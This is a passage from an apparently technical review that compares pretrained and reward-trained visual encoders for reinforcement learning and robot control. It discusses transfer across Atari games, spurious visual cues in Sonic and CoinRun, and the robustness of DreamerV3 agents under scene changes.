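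That recommendation makes sense for ranking pretrained encoders, but not for comparing them with reward-trained ones, because that comparison requires reinforcement learning and therefore many seeds. In CortexBench, R3M's 32-point deficit in ImageNav is probably too large to be noise, but MVP's 6-point advantage is less certain.

More recent work has not settled which encoders are best for control. Dong and colleagues found no single best encoder among the nine they compared, and *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026) describes the conclusions of existing studies as varied and sometimes conflicting. Its cloning experiments on inserting one part into another suggest that information about where the parts touch is useful. General-purpose encoders are not specifically trained to represent this information.

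### Why a good general encoder can lose

Many encoders end by averaging their features over the whole image, which can lose location and detail. If the features at each place describe what is there, moving a cup from left to right can leave the average almost unchanged. This does not matter for naming the cup, but a robot has to know where to reach. The advantage of earlier layers in MuJoCo fits this explanation. Parisi and colleagues compressed those layers to the size of the last one, so the number of features cannot explain the advantage.

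*Patch Policy* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the policy separate features for each image patch. Of the five encoders it compares in this way, the self-supervised encoders DINOv2 and WebSSL worked best for policies that imitate demonstrations.

Keeping a grid of features isn't always enough, though. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a ResNet trained on labelled photographs supplied features for 49 places in each view. Policies that used it, trained by behaviour cloning, succeeded in 37.0% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 95.8% for policies that used a vision transformer that started from DINOv2's weights. The ResNet's features were enough to identify the task perfectly, so its policies apparently lacked the visual detail to carry it out.

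**Features unsuited to the value function.** Echchahed and Castro count continuity among the marks of a good representation, meaning that images with similar features should have similar values. For some moderate constant $L$, any two images should satisfy

$$|V(o)-V(o')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $V$ is the value and $x$ and $x'$ are the features of the two images. Suppose a gripper holds a cube in one image and just misses it in the other. The pictures are nearly identical, so a pretrained encoder may put their features only 0.01 apart. If the values are 1 and 0, $L$ must be at least 100, and the value network has to learn a very steep function. Training on value errors can move the two feature vectors apart, but only if the encoder isn't frozen.

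MAE's failure with visual reward shows that distances between features can be a very poor measure of progress on a task. But MVP, which also learned by masked reconstruction, did well in both reinforcement learning suites of CortexBench. A policy network can learn to amplify a weak but useful direction in the features, which a fixed distance formula cannot do. Poor distances may therefore slow learning without preventing it.

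A pretrained encoder can do worse when its pretraining images don't match the task. Majumdar and colleagues pretrained one large encoder on Ego4D, first-person video that mostly shows people handling objects, and it scored 55.8 in ImageNav, a navigation task. Adding video of indoor navigation raised the score to 70.5, while adding a similar amount of manipulation video instead raised it to 65.5.

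Parisi and colleagues seem to contradict this, since in their MuJoCo settings an encoder pretrained on simulator images did worse than one pretrained on photographs. But their simulator images came only from the demonstrations, and they note that a larger or more varied set might have done better. The adapted version of VC-1 trained first on a large, varied collection of images and then on images from the task. In all four suites with few demonstrations, it did better than both the original VC-1 and an encoder trained only on the task's images.

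A frozen encoder can't correct any of these faults, but fine-tuning can make performance worse. VC-1's score on Adroit fell from 59.3 to 15.9 after fine-tuning, which Majumdar and colleagues attribute to training a large network on too few images.

Hansen and colleagues showed that augmentation can prevent such a collapse in some encoders. With policies trained by behavior cloning on the same hand tasks, R3M scored 64.0 when frozen, 55.5 after fine-tuning, and 80.5 after fine-tuning with random shifts, well above the 63.1 of their network trained from scratch. MVP scored 44.0, 18.7 and 31.1 under the same three conditions, so fine-tuning hurt it even with random shifts. Hansen and colleagues suspect that vision transformers are harder to fine-tune than ResNets.

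A compromise is to train only part of the encoder. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2 learn faster when only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet is trained further. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is, judging by its title, negative about pretrained encoders.

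### Several pretrained encoders in one agent

No single encoder is best for every task, so an agent might do better with several. In *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with PPO on three Atari games. They pretrained several small networks without reward on a million frames of random play from each game. These networks learned to separate moving objects, find key points on objects, or represent the game's state with the contrastive method of Anand and colleagues.

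The agent converts each frozen network's output into a vector $E_i$ of a common size. A small network then compares $E_i$ with a summary of the current screen and assigns it a weight $w_i$. The policy receives the weighted sum

$$R=\sum_i w_iE_i$$

with the weights scaled to add up to 1, so the agent can rely on different networks at different moments.

After 10 million steps, the agent with pretrained networks matched an ordinary PPO agent's perfect score of 21 in Pong and beat it in Ms. Pac-Man with a score of 2,530. Piccoli and colleagues also trained the same networks from random weights along with the policy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, that version did worse than both the pretrained version and the ordinary PPO agent, which has a smaller encoder. The extra networks therefore helped only when they were pretrained, and reward alone was enough to train the small encoder but not the larger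 set.

Pretraining alone was not enough either. An agent using Swin, a single large transformer pretrained on other images, also did worse than ordinary PPO in those two games, as did an agent that averaged the outputs of the pretrained networks. The successful agent also had more data, with a million pretraining frames per game on top of its 10 million steps.

### Adapting an encoder through its inputs

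In *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion Models in Robotic Control*, Shin, Heo and colleagues (2025) adapt an encoder to a task without changing its weights. Their encoder is Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text by removing noise step by step. To get features, they add noise to a compressed version of the robot's camera image, pass the result through the denoising network and record the activity of the network's intermediate layers. The text prompt influences which parts of the image these features emphasise.

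Ordinary descriptions of the scene helped in a button-pressing task, where the network linked the words to the right parts of the image. They hurt performance in a task where a simplified simulated cheetah runs, because the network failed to connect words such as "cheetah" with the figure on the screen.

Shin and colleagues therefore replaced the words with vectors learned from the cloning loss, and added vectors that another vision encoder computed from each frame. They report better results than VC-1. But fine-tuning the diffusion model itself reduced success rates by more than 80% compared with the frozen version, which they attribute to overfitting.

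Other recent gains also come from policies trained by behavior cloning. *SPARK* (2026) reports that training the encoders further to represent the visual state adds 5.3 percentage points for CLIP and 4.0 for DINOv2. These studies improve pretrained encoders but don't compare them with reward-trained ones.

### Planning with a video encoder

A robot can also use pretrained features without learning a policy. The encoder of *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video. A second model then learned from less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the features will change after a given action. The robot receives a picture of the goal, uses this model to predict the outcomes of different actions, and chooses the actions whose predicted features are closest to those of the picture. With this method, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects without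 any reward or further training on site.

Like the visual reward function of Hu and colleagues, this kind of planning needs distances between features to track progress towards the goal. An encoder that works well for cloning could still fail here. Planning is also slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, reports about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates pixels.

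V-JEPA 2 shows that features learned without reward can support some real manipulation. To show that they are better than reward-trained features, someone would have to train an agent by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Features learned without reward may also lack information a planner needs. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), encoders trained together with a model that predicts their features omitted physical quantities needed for planning. Adding a loss for those quantities improved the plans.

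### Learning speed and compute

Engineers often choose a pretrained encoder to save training time. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling cables, trains an agent by first cloning a policy that has access to the true state and then refining the result with PPO. The agent uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder on the grounds that learning features from reward is slow and wasteful, but this is a reason for the design rather than the result of a measured comparison.

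A fair test would give both agents the same total compute, including pretraining, and use a strong from-scratch baseline. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest evidence is still the timings from Hansen and colleagues, which compare their from-scratch network with the fastest of the three frozen encoders.

| Measurement | From scratch, with random shifts | Fastest frozen encoder |
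|---|---|---|
| Cloning on Adroit, seconds per training step | 0.263 | 0.003 |
| Running the cloned policy, seconds per episode | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| DrQ-v2, seconds per 1,000 frames | 10.20 | 13.00 |
| PPO, seconds per iteration | 19.40 | 11.90 |

In behavior cloning, the frozen encoder processes each demonstration image only once, which makes each training step nearly 90 times faster. In reinforcement learning, the larger encoder has to process new images throughout training. Training with it was faster with PPO but slower with DrQ-v2.

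These timings exclude pretraining, which Hansen and colleagues treat as work done once because many tasks can share the encoder. Majumdar and colleagues used more than 10,000 GPU-hours to train their models, so the overall saving in computing time depends on how many tasks reuse the encoder.

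## Which features carry over better to new tasks?

Sharing one encoder among many tasks saves computing time only if its features work on tasks it was not trained on. That depends on how much the new task differs from the training, and researchers use "transfer" for at least three degrees of difference.

The closest new tasks keep the same world and change only the reward, as in Wang and colleagues' test of 173 goal positions in one maze. Tasks further away are of a familiar kind but take place in a related world with new objects and layouts. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car that learns in cities A and B and then has to drive in C and D. The furthest tasks are of an unfamiliar kind, as when an encoder trained on shooting games has to support a board game. The same feature can help at one distance and not at another. For example, a feature that encodes the position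 of the player's ship helps in almost any shooting game but not in Othello, which has no ship.

### How a transfer test works

The experimenter trains an encoder on one or more source tasks, discards the layers after it, and attaches new layers with random weights. The new layers then learn the target task from a limited amount of data, while the encoder either stays frozen or keeps learning. The limit matters because an agent with plenty of data could learn good features from scratch.

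Two baselines help interpret the result. Training the same network entirely from random weights shows whether reusing the encoder helped. Freezing an encoder at its random weights shows how well the new layers can perform without learned features from the encoder.

Testing a pretrained encoder only with its weights frozen can hide the benefit of pretraining. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* reports that policies with a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder succeeded in 97.0% of attempts on the LIBERO manipulation tasks. With the encoder frozen, they succeeded in 77.2%, slightly below the 78.1% for a vision transformer trained from random weights.

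Fine-tuning isn't always better, though. *TD-JEPA* (2025) presents a method that learns features without reward, so that an agent can later pursue different rewards in the same environment. Freezing these features sometimes worked better than fully fine-tuning them in a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, but it limited performance in the DeepMind Control Suite.

### One dataset, eleven objectives

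Most comparisons of pretrained encoders also vary the data and the architecture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) held both constant in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same ResNet-50 on the same 10 million steps of play, 200,000 from each of 50 Atari games. The data came from DQN agents at ten stages of training, so it includes both poor and competent play.

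The eleven objectives use increasing amounts of information from these records:

- **Images.** CURL is a contrastive method like SimCLR. MAE uses masked reconstruction, though here it hides parts of the convolutional features instead of image patches.
- **Video.** ATC matches a screen with the one three steps later. A simplified version of R3M does the same but must also tell that screen from one six steps later. SiamMAE reconstructs a mostly hidden screen with the help of an earlier one.
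- **Demonstrations, which add the actions.** Besides behavioural cloning, this group has IDM, which infers the action from two successive screens, and SPR, which predicts the features of future screens from the current one and the actions.
- **Trajectories, which add the rewards.** A decision transformer predicts the action from the screens so far and the total reward still to come. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates action values, as DQN does, but from a fixed set of records.

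Only CQL gives a reward-trained encoder in the strict sense. The decision transformer receives the return as an input and learns to predict actions. For a recorded screen $o$ and action $a$, CQL's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(o,a')}-Q(o,a)\Big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ is the usual error between the value estimate and its target. The term in brackets lowers the estimates for all actions relative to the recorded one. Without it, the network could greatly overestimate an action that rarely appears in the records, and it has no chance to try the action and find out. Kim and colleagues tested one version that learns from squared errors (CQL-M) and another that predicts a whole distribution of returns (CQL-D).

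They then froze each encoder and trained new layers for one game at a time. The games form three groups: the 50 from pretraining, 10 new ones from the same genres, such as Pong and Seaquest, and 5 with unfamiliar tasks. These five are BasicMath, Othello, HumanCannonball (aiming a projectile), Klax (matching and stacking colours) and Surround (avoiding trails). They trained the new layers either by behavioural cloning from 50,000 frames of expert play or by reinforcement learning with Rainbow for 50,000 steps.

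In the table, 0 is the score for random play and 100 is the score for a reference agent. Each number is the mean of the middle half of the results, with three seeds per game. The reference agent is a DQN for the familiar and related games but a briefly trained Rainbow agent for the unfamiliar ones, so scores in the "unfamiliar" columns can't be compared with scores in the other columns.

| Pretraining | Cloning: familiar | Cloning: related | Cloning: unfamiliar | RL: familiar | RL: related | RL: unfamiliar |
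|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random, frozen) | −0.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.7 |
| MAE | 5.5 | 2.7 | 26.4 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| CURL | 7.1 | 9.3 | 35.5 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| ATC | 13.9 | 16.4 | 53.7 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| SiamMAE | 22.1 | 14.4 | 49.6 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| R3M, simplified | 22.0 | 16.1 | 48.3 | 11.5 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | 21.4 | 23.1 | 44.0 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
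| SPR | 26.6 | 15.8 | 39.6 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 7.4 |
| IDM | 26.4 | 22.0 | 53.2 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 16.0 |
| Decision transformer | 28.3 | 20.9 | 41.9 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 13.9 |
| CQL-M | 33.0 | 20.3 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 17.6 | 7.3 |
| CQL-D | 31.6 | 19.2 | 48.6 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 6.4 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that learning from images and video helps however much the new games differ from the training games, while learning from actions and rewards helps mainly in familiar games. The results for familiar games clearly support the second claim, since the two CQL encoders scored highest there in both cloning and reinforcement learning. They also led when the same games ran in a different mode, with changes such as new colours or shapes.

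The results for related games fit the conclusion less well. The paper describes reward-based objectives as lagging behind video-based ones in these games, but in cloning, all three reward-based encoders beat all three video-based ones. CQL-M also had the highest score in reinforcement learning. Reward-trained features therefore transferred well to related games.

CQL no longer led in the unfamiliar games. CQL-M came ninth of the eleven pretrained encoders in cloning, and both versions were near the bottom in reinforcement learning. In cloning, however, the CQL encoders still scored far above random features, with 39.0 and 48.6 compared with 5.2.

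Averages for each group of objectives also hide differences within the group. In reinforcement learning on related games, the best pretrained encoder, CQL-M, and the worst, the decision transformer, both belong to the trajectory group. In the unfamiliar games, the decision transformer does better than CQL-M. Pretraining with reward can evidently produce quite different features, depending on whether the network predicts values or receives the return as an input.

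Kim and colleagues looked for a reason using Eigen-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions an encoder responds to most. In Space Invaders, the CQL-D and behavioural cloning encoders responded most to the player's ship, while the ATC encoder did not. The same happened in Assault, a related shooting game that was new to all three. A feature for the player's ship would explain good transfer between shooting games, but the evidence is a few example images, which don't measure what the policies used.

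### How firm is the result for unfamiliar games?

Five games are a small sample, and two of them barely distinguish the encoders. In Othello, every encoder beat the reference agent in cloning, even the one with random weights. In Klax, the best encoder scored 67 points, compared with about 2,125 for the reference agent. The averages therefore depend largely on the other three games.

ATC outscored CQL-D in cloning, 53.7 to 48.6, only because of HumanCannonball, where it scored 2.81 and CQL-D scored 1.34. CQL-D scored higher in each of the other four unfamiliar games. In reinforcement learning, no encoder reached more than 16% of the reference score in these games, so the agents had learned little after 50,000 steps.

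The amount of pretraining data also affects the comparison. The table shows the cloning scores for ATC and CQL-D at three dataset sizes.

| Steps of play in pretraining | ATC: familiar | ATC: related | ATC: unfamiliar | CQL-D: familiar | CQL-D: related | CQL-D: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.1 | 12.4 | 58.2 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 38.4 |
| 10 million | 13.9 | 16.4 | 53.7 | 31.6 | 19.2 | 48.6 |
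| 100 million | 15.9 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 39.4 | 16.1 | 50.4 |

In the unfamiliar games, ATC's advantage shrinks from about 20 points to half a point as the dataset grows. If this trend is real, reward-trained features can overcome their disadvantage, but they need more data to become general. The evidence is weak because it comes from the same five games. The networks were also trained for only 10 passes through the largest dataset, compared with 100 through the others.

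The skill level of the recorded play had a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues pretrained CQL-D only on the later, more skilled stages of the DQN agents, its cloning score rose from 31.6 to 34.2 in the familiar games but fell from 48.6 to 38.3 in the unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar games, behavioural cloning also lost 11 points and ATC lost 4.5. The researchers attribute this to skilled play being repetitive, so the encoder sees less variety. An ordinary reward-trained agent has the same problem, because its data become more repetitive as it improves.

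Frozen features also don't always beat a network trained from scratch. According to Kim and colleagues, the video-based encoders did slightly better than a ResNet-50 trained from random weights. When they repeated the cloning test with a smaller ResNet-18 and four of the objectives, the network trained from scratch scored 25.1 in the familiar games, well above the best frozen encoder, CQL-D, at 18.4. In the related games, it scored 15.6, and the encoders from ATC, behavioural cloning and CQL-D scored between 15.3 and 16.6. A smaller frozen encoder may therefore offer little advantage over training a new one.

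### Value learning on 40 games

A larger experiment tests value learning under more favorable conditions. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) applied CQL to stored DQN experience from 40 Atari games. Their smaller dataset has 400 million steps of mostly mediocre play, averaging 51% of the human score, and their larger one has 2 billion steps. The games share an encoder and all the layers after it except the output layer, which is separate for each game.

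Earlier work had found that CQL did not improve with larger networks. Kumar and colleagues found that it improved steadily with network size after they replaced the IMPALA convolutional network, a common choice in reinforcement learning, with ResNets. Learning a distribution of returns instead of a single value also helped, as did scaling every feature vector to length 1. With the largest ResNet, learning a distribution raised the median score on the training games from 59.5% of human performance to 98.9%. Earlier value-trained networks therefore performed poorly at least partly because of their design.

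When trained on the mediocre data, the full agent reached 77.8% of human performance, well above the play in that data. A decision transformer trained on the same data reached 30.6%. This shows that value learning can combine good parts of different games into a better policy, but the agent was still tested on the games it trained on.

Kumar and colleagues tested transfer on five games that the encoder had not been trained on: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Star Gunner and Pong. They attached new layers and fine-tuned the network on 1% of a DQN agent's experience. The fine-tuned network performed on average 45% better than the same network trained from scratch. It also performed 82% better than the other pretraining methods, which included a decision transformer, CPC and MAE.

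The 45% gain shows that reward-derived features can transfer, at least if the encoder has learned from many games and can keep learning. The same architecture with random weights did worse, so the gain must come from pretraining. However, the main experiments had only one seed because the models were so expensive to train.

The 82% figure is much weaker evidence for value learning over self-supervision, because the MAE encoder stayed frozen while the value-trained ResNet was fine-tuned. The MAE encoder was a vision transformer of about the same size, 80 million parameters, and learned from frames of the same games. The CPC result came from another study. MAE may also have been a weak baseline, since it had the lowest cloning scores of the pretrained encoders in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, masked reconstruction did worst in games with small objects, which agrees with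 Anand and colleagues' probe results. A fine-tuned ATC encoder with the same ResNet would have been a stronger baseline.

The two Atari studies seem to disagree about reward mostly because their new games differed in how closely they resembled the pretraining games. Kumar and colleagues tested five new games, all from familiar genres. Kim and colleagues classed two of these, Alien and Pong, as related games and used the other three for pretraining. Value-trained features did well in both studies when the new games were this similar to the pretraining games. Kumar and colleagues did not test any game like BasicMath or Othello.

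They also trained agents on new modes of games from the training set, using reinforcement learning instead of stored data. One mode of Breakout hides the bricks unless the ball has just hit one, and one mode of Freeway has buses and faster traffic. After 3 million frames, the agent with the value-trained encoder beat both an agent trained from scratch and a DQN that had trained on the new mode for 50 million frames. The frozen MAE encoder did poorly.

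But when Kumar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on an entirely new game, Space Invaders, none of the pretrained encoders worked well. They suspect exploration was the problem. Stored data already contain rewarding moments, but an agent that learns by playing has to find them. Good visual features can help the agent recognise a situation but may not help it reach that situation.

### Comparisons with DINO and V-JEPA encoders

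Recent work on general-purpose encoders rarely matches the conditions of the Atari studies. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) compares frozen DINOv2, DINOv3, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 encoders on robot control, using the same demonstrations, the same later networks and 21,360 training updates for each. It also shrinks the images for DINOv2 so that the encoder divides them into the same 14-by-14 grid as V-JEPA. However, the encoders were pretrained on different images and videos. The comparison is useful for choosing among such encoders, but it does not include features learned from reward.

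*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) compares agents that learn their own encoders with agents that use frozen DINOv2, but it changes the appearance of the surroundings, not the task. The encoders are also not matched, since the two kinds of agent can differ in image resolution and the number of past frames they receive, as well as in their training.

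Kim and colleagues' comparison is the only one above that includes both reward-trained and self-supervised features and also matches the pretraining data, the architecture and the treatment of the encoder during the test. This control limited the scale of the comparison. A ResNet-50 trained on small grey Atari screens may not behave like a large DINOv2 or V-JEPA encoder trained on real-world photographs or video, so the ranking of objectives might not hold for those larger encoders.

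### One reward, many rewards and no reward

Echchahed and Castro separate the choice between reward-based and reward-free learning from the choice between single-task and multi-task learning. Calling features "reward-trained" specifies only the first choice, but the second has a large effect on transfer.

Features learned from the reward of a single task can transfer to a similar goal in the same world. Beyond that, they transferred unreliably in Halvagal and colleagues' Atari experiments and, with the standard activation function, in Wang and colleagues' maze. The claim that reward makes features narrow is most likely to be true of features trained on a single task.

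Features learned from reward on many tasks transfer well to new tasks of a familiar kind. This was true of Wijmans and colleagues' navigation encoders. In the Atari studies, value learning on 40 or 50 games produced features that helped in new games from the same genres. In games from unfamiliar genres, these features were still much better than random ones when the policy learned by cloning, but most video-based features did at least as well with the usual 10 million steps of data.

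Leaving out reward does not by itself make features general. In cloning on unfamiliar games, the five encoders trained without actions or rewards scored from 26.4 to 53.7, a wider spread than the gap between CQL-M and ATC. Those with video-based objectives did best, probably because they have to represent how things move. In cloning on related games, even these did worse than the encoders trained on rewards. The encoders trained without reward still benefited from it indirectly, because their training data came from DQN agents playing for points.

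Adding more rewards also adds more kinds of images, since each game has its own screens. Kim and colleagues pretrained all their encoders on 50 games, so their results can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require training CQL and ATC on a single game with the same total number of frames, then testing both on the same new games.

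## Which features fail first when the scene changes?

In a test of distribution shift, the experimenter changes the lighting, the textures or the objects in view while the agent does a task it already knows. Unlike a transfer test, which lets the agent learn a new task before scoring, this test allows no further learning. Any fall in performance shows how much the agent's features and policy depended on the old appearance.

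### Cues that only work in training

An agent can earn reward by relying on image features unrelated to how its environment works. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) calls this observational overfitting and gives an example from the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where an agent is rewarded for moving right through 47 training levels. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen. The game runs the same way every time, so the timer indicates how far the agent has got. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

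Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the standard DQN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the IMPALA network. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably real but modest. Besides the timer, the saliency maps highlighted clouds and background textures, which are also misleading cues because they scroll past as Sonic advances.

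A linear example shows why training doesn't correct this. Suppose the true state is a vector $s$ and the best action is $Ps$ for some matrix $P$. The agent sees the state only through two other matrices:

$$o=\begin{bmatrix}W_c\\W_\theta\end{bmatrix}s$$

Here $W_c$ is the same in every level, like the look of the game's hero, and $W_\theta$ differs between levels, like the scenery. Each preserves all the information in $s$, with $W_c^\top W_c=W_\theta^\top W_\theta=I$. Now consider the policies

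$$a=\begin{bmatrix}\alpha PW_c^\top & (1-\alpha)PW_\theta^\top\end{bmatrix}o$$

In a single training level, the action is $\alpha Ps+(1-\alpha)Ps=Ps$ for any $\alpha$, so a policy that relies on the hero ($\alpha=1$) earns the same reward as one that relies on the scenery ($\alpha=0$). In a new level with scenery $W_{\theta'}$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha)PW_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}s$, which is mostly noise, and only the policy with $\alpha=1$ still works. Song and colleagues proved, for a one-step version of this problem, that gradient descent from random weights does not remove the scenery term. In simulations of the full problem, the performance loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery dimensions.

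The argument doesn't depend on reward. Behavioural cloning in the same level would also score every value of $\alpha$ equally, because its loss depends only on the actions. Even with a pretrained encoder, the policy can learn to use the scenery if the encoder's features describe both the hero and the scenery.

The network's design also matters. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. All of them scored 9 or 10 in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. In another experiment, they showed three common reinforcement learning networks only the scenery, so the networks had to memorise each level to do well. The smallest network could memorise 30 levels, but the largest could not memorise two. The largest also generalised best in ordinary training. Size and architecture are therefore confounds in tests of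 robustness too.

### Sliding puzzles with new pictures

*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more complete failure in a visual version of the 8-tile sliding puzzle. The tiles are pieces of a photograph, and the agent slides them until the photograph is whole. Before training, the program draws a pool of pictures from ImageNet, and each episode uses one of them. The reward depends on how far the tiles are from their proper places, so the rules and the reward are the same for every picture.

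PPO, DreamerV3 and SAC (soft actor-critic, which learns from stored experience) were each trained with five seeds for up to 10 million steps. All three solved the puzzle reliably with one picture. PPO's success rate fell to 47% with a pool of 10 pictures. SAC solved 98% of puzzles with 20 pictures but 7% with 50. DreamerV3 solved 87% with 50 pictures and 29% with 100.

De Oliveira and colleagues then tested the PPO and SAC agents on altered versions of their training pictures. The alterations included cropping or shifting the image and removing, swapping or inverting its colours. The table gives success rates for agents trained on five pictures.

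| Agent | Addition to ordinary training | Training pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 86% | 53% |
| PPO | Starts with an encoder trained on the same pictures | 100% | 53% |
| PPO | Starts with an encoder trained on other pictures | 90% | 52% |
| SAC | None | 100% | 58% |
| SAC | Grey and colour-swapped copies | 100% | 42% |
| SAC | Contrastive loss | 100% | 44% |
| SAC | Prediction of future features | 69% | 21% |
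| SAC | Autoencoder | 100% | 64% |
| SAC | Variational autoencoder | 100% | 30% |

The scores on altered pictures have margins of error of 8 to 16 points, so the autoencoder's lead over plain SAC could be due to chance. The other reward-free losses did no better than plain SAC, and two did clearly worse. Training on grey and colour-swapped copies didn't help, even though the test included those same alterations.

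The PPO and SAC agents almost never succeeded on wholly unseen pictures, regardless of the losses used or the number of training pictures. De Oliveira and colleagues report the same failure for DreamerV3 in their main text, but say in an appendix that they did not compute its scores.

They conclude that the agents memorised their pictures. That seems right, but an unseen picture is an unusually hard test. In most tests of distribution shift, the part of the scene that changes is irrelevant to the task. Here the picture determines where each tile belongs, and the agent has never seen the new picture whole. To place the tiles correctly, the agent would need some knowledge of how photographs fit together, such as the fact that edges continue from one tile to the next. Five or even 50 pictures may be too few to learn this, with or without reward.

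An encoder pretrained on millions of photographs might encode that knowledge, but the study doesn't include one. Its "pretrained" encoders were trained with PPO on the same puzzle. De Oliveira and colleagues present the version trained on other pictures as a stand-in for a general-purpose encoder, but it is a poor one because it was trained from reward and on very few images.

The puzzle also shows that a linear probe fitted on familiar images can reach perfect accuracy with features that fail when the image changes. When SAC was trained with a single picture, a probe predicted the arrangement of the tiles from its encoder's features with 100% accuracy. But the agent solved only 45% of puzzles when the picture was altered, and none with a new picture.

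### Two studies of DreamerV3 that seem to disagree

The sharpest disagreement over pretrained encoders concerns world-model agents. Researchers from Bosch and the University of Freiburg found in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that agents with frozen encoders learned no faster and generalised worse than agents that trained their own. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson reached nearly the opposite conclusion about generalisation in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The table compares the two papers' methods.

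| | Bosch study | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
| Tasks | Five from the DeepMind Control Suite, four robot manipulation tasks, one search for objects in rooms | Picking up objects from a table, driving on a motorway |
| Pretrained encoders | CLIP, DINOv2, R3M, VC-1 and others | CLIP and DINOv2 |
| Treatment of the encoder | Frozen | Frozen, last quarter of layers fine-tuned, or fully fine-tuned |
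| Features from DINOv2 | One vector per image | One vector for each of 256 patches |
| What DreamerV3 reconstructs when it uses a pretrained encoder | The encoder's features | The image |
| Seeds per task | Six, or four for the room task and TD-MPC2 | Three |

TD-MPC2 is also a world-model agent, but it doesn't reconstruct images, and it uses its model to plan its actions.

The Bosch team varied the scenes during training. In the Control Suite, for example, they changed the background colour and made parts of the body up to 30% larger or smaller. They trained the agents on 80% of these variations and tested them on the other 20%. The test colours and sizes were therefore new to the agents, but the agents had already trained with variation in both.

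On average, the encoders trained from scratch did best in both the training and the test scenes. VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder that did well across the different kinds of task. (The paper shows these scores only in charts.) The Bosch team also pretrained autoencoders on images from the tasks themselves, and these also did worse than the encoders trained from scratch, so unfamiliar pretraining images can't fully explain why pretrained encoders did worse.

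The Bosch team suggests that the frozen features made reward hard to predict. On a pendulum task, they measured how well each agent's model predicted rewards and future features. Agents with larger errors in predicted reward tended to perform worse (correlation −0.66). The correlation for errors in predicted features was only −0.22 and could easily be chance. The encoders trained from scratch also placed high-reward and low-reward states further apart. If this explanation is correct, learning from reward gave those encoders' features an advantage that persisted in the test scenes.

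But the frozen encoders were at a disadvantage for another reason. DreamerV3 had to reconstruct the image when it trained its own encoder, but only the encoder's output when it used a frozen one. With a frozen encoder, the rest of the model therefore wasn't trained to recover details that the encoder had left out.

### Harder changes reverse the result

Jones and colleagues began with a test much like the Bosch team's, in which a robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to pick up an object and carry it to a marked place. The easy test used new objects in positions slightly outside the training area. The agent with the from-scratch encoder did best, as it had in the training scenes, and performance fell by an average of only 4.7% across all the agents. This agrees with the Bosch result.

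The hard test also replaced the light wooden table with a darker one. The agents had trained only with the light table. The driving agents had likewise trained only in bright, mostly clear weather. Their weaker tests added cloud, fog and rain, and their stronger tests were in the dark with fog or heavy rain.

Jones and colleagues scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible return is 1. The next table shows what percentage of its training-scene score each agent lost. A loss of more than 100% means the agent did worse than a random policy.

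| Change of scene | From scratch | Pretrained encoder with the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Darker table, new objects and positions | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partly fine-tuned) |
| Driving in cloud, fog and rain | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Driving in the dark with fog or heavy rain | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

The frozen and partly fine-tuned pretrained encoders were the most robust in both tasks. On the darker table, the fully fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 agents failed like the from-scratch agent, and all of them tended to turn the camera away from the table. In the driving task, the fully fine-tuned agents did fairly well in the weaker tests but failed in the stronger ones.

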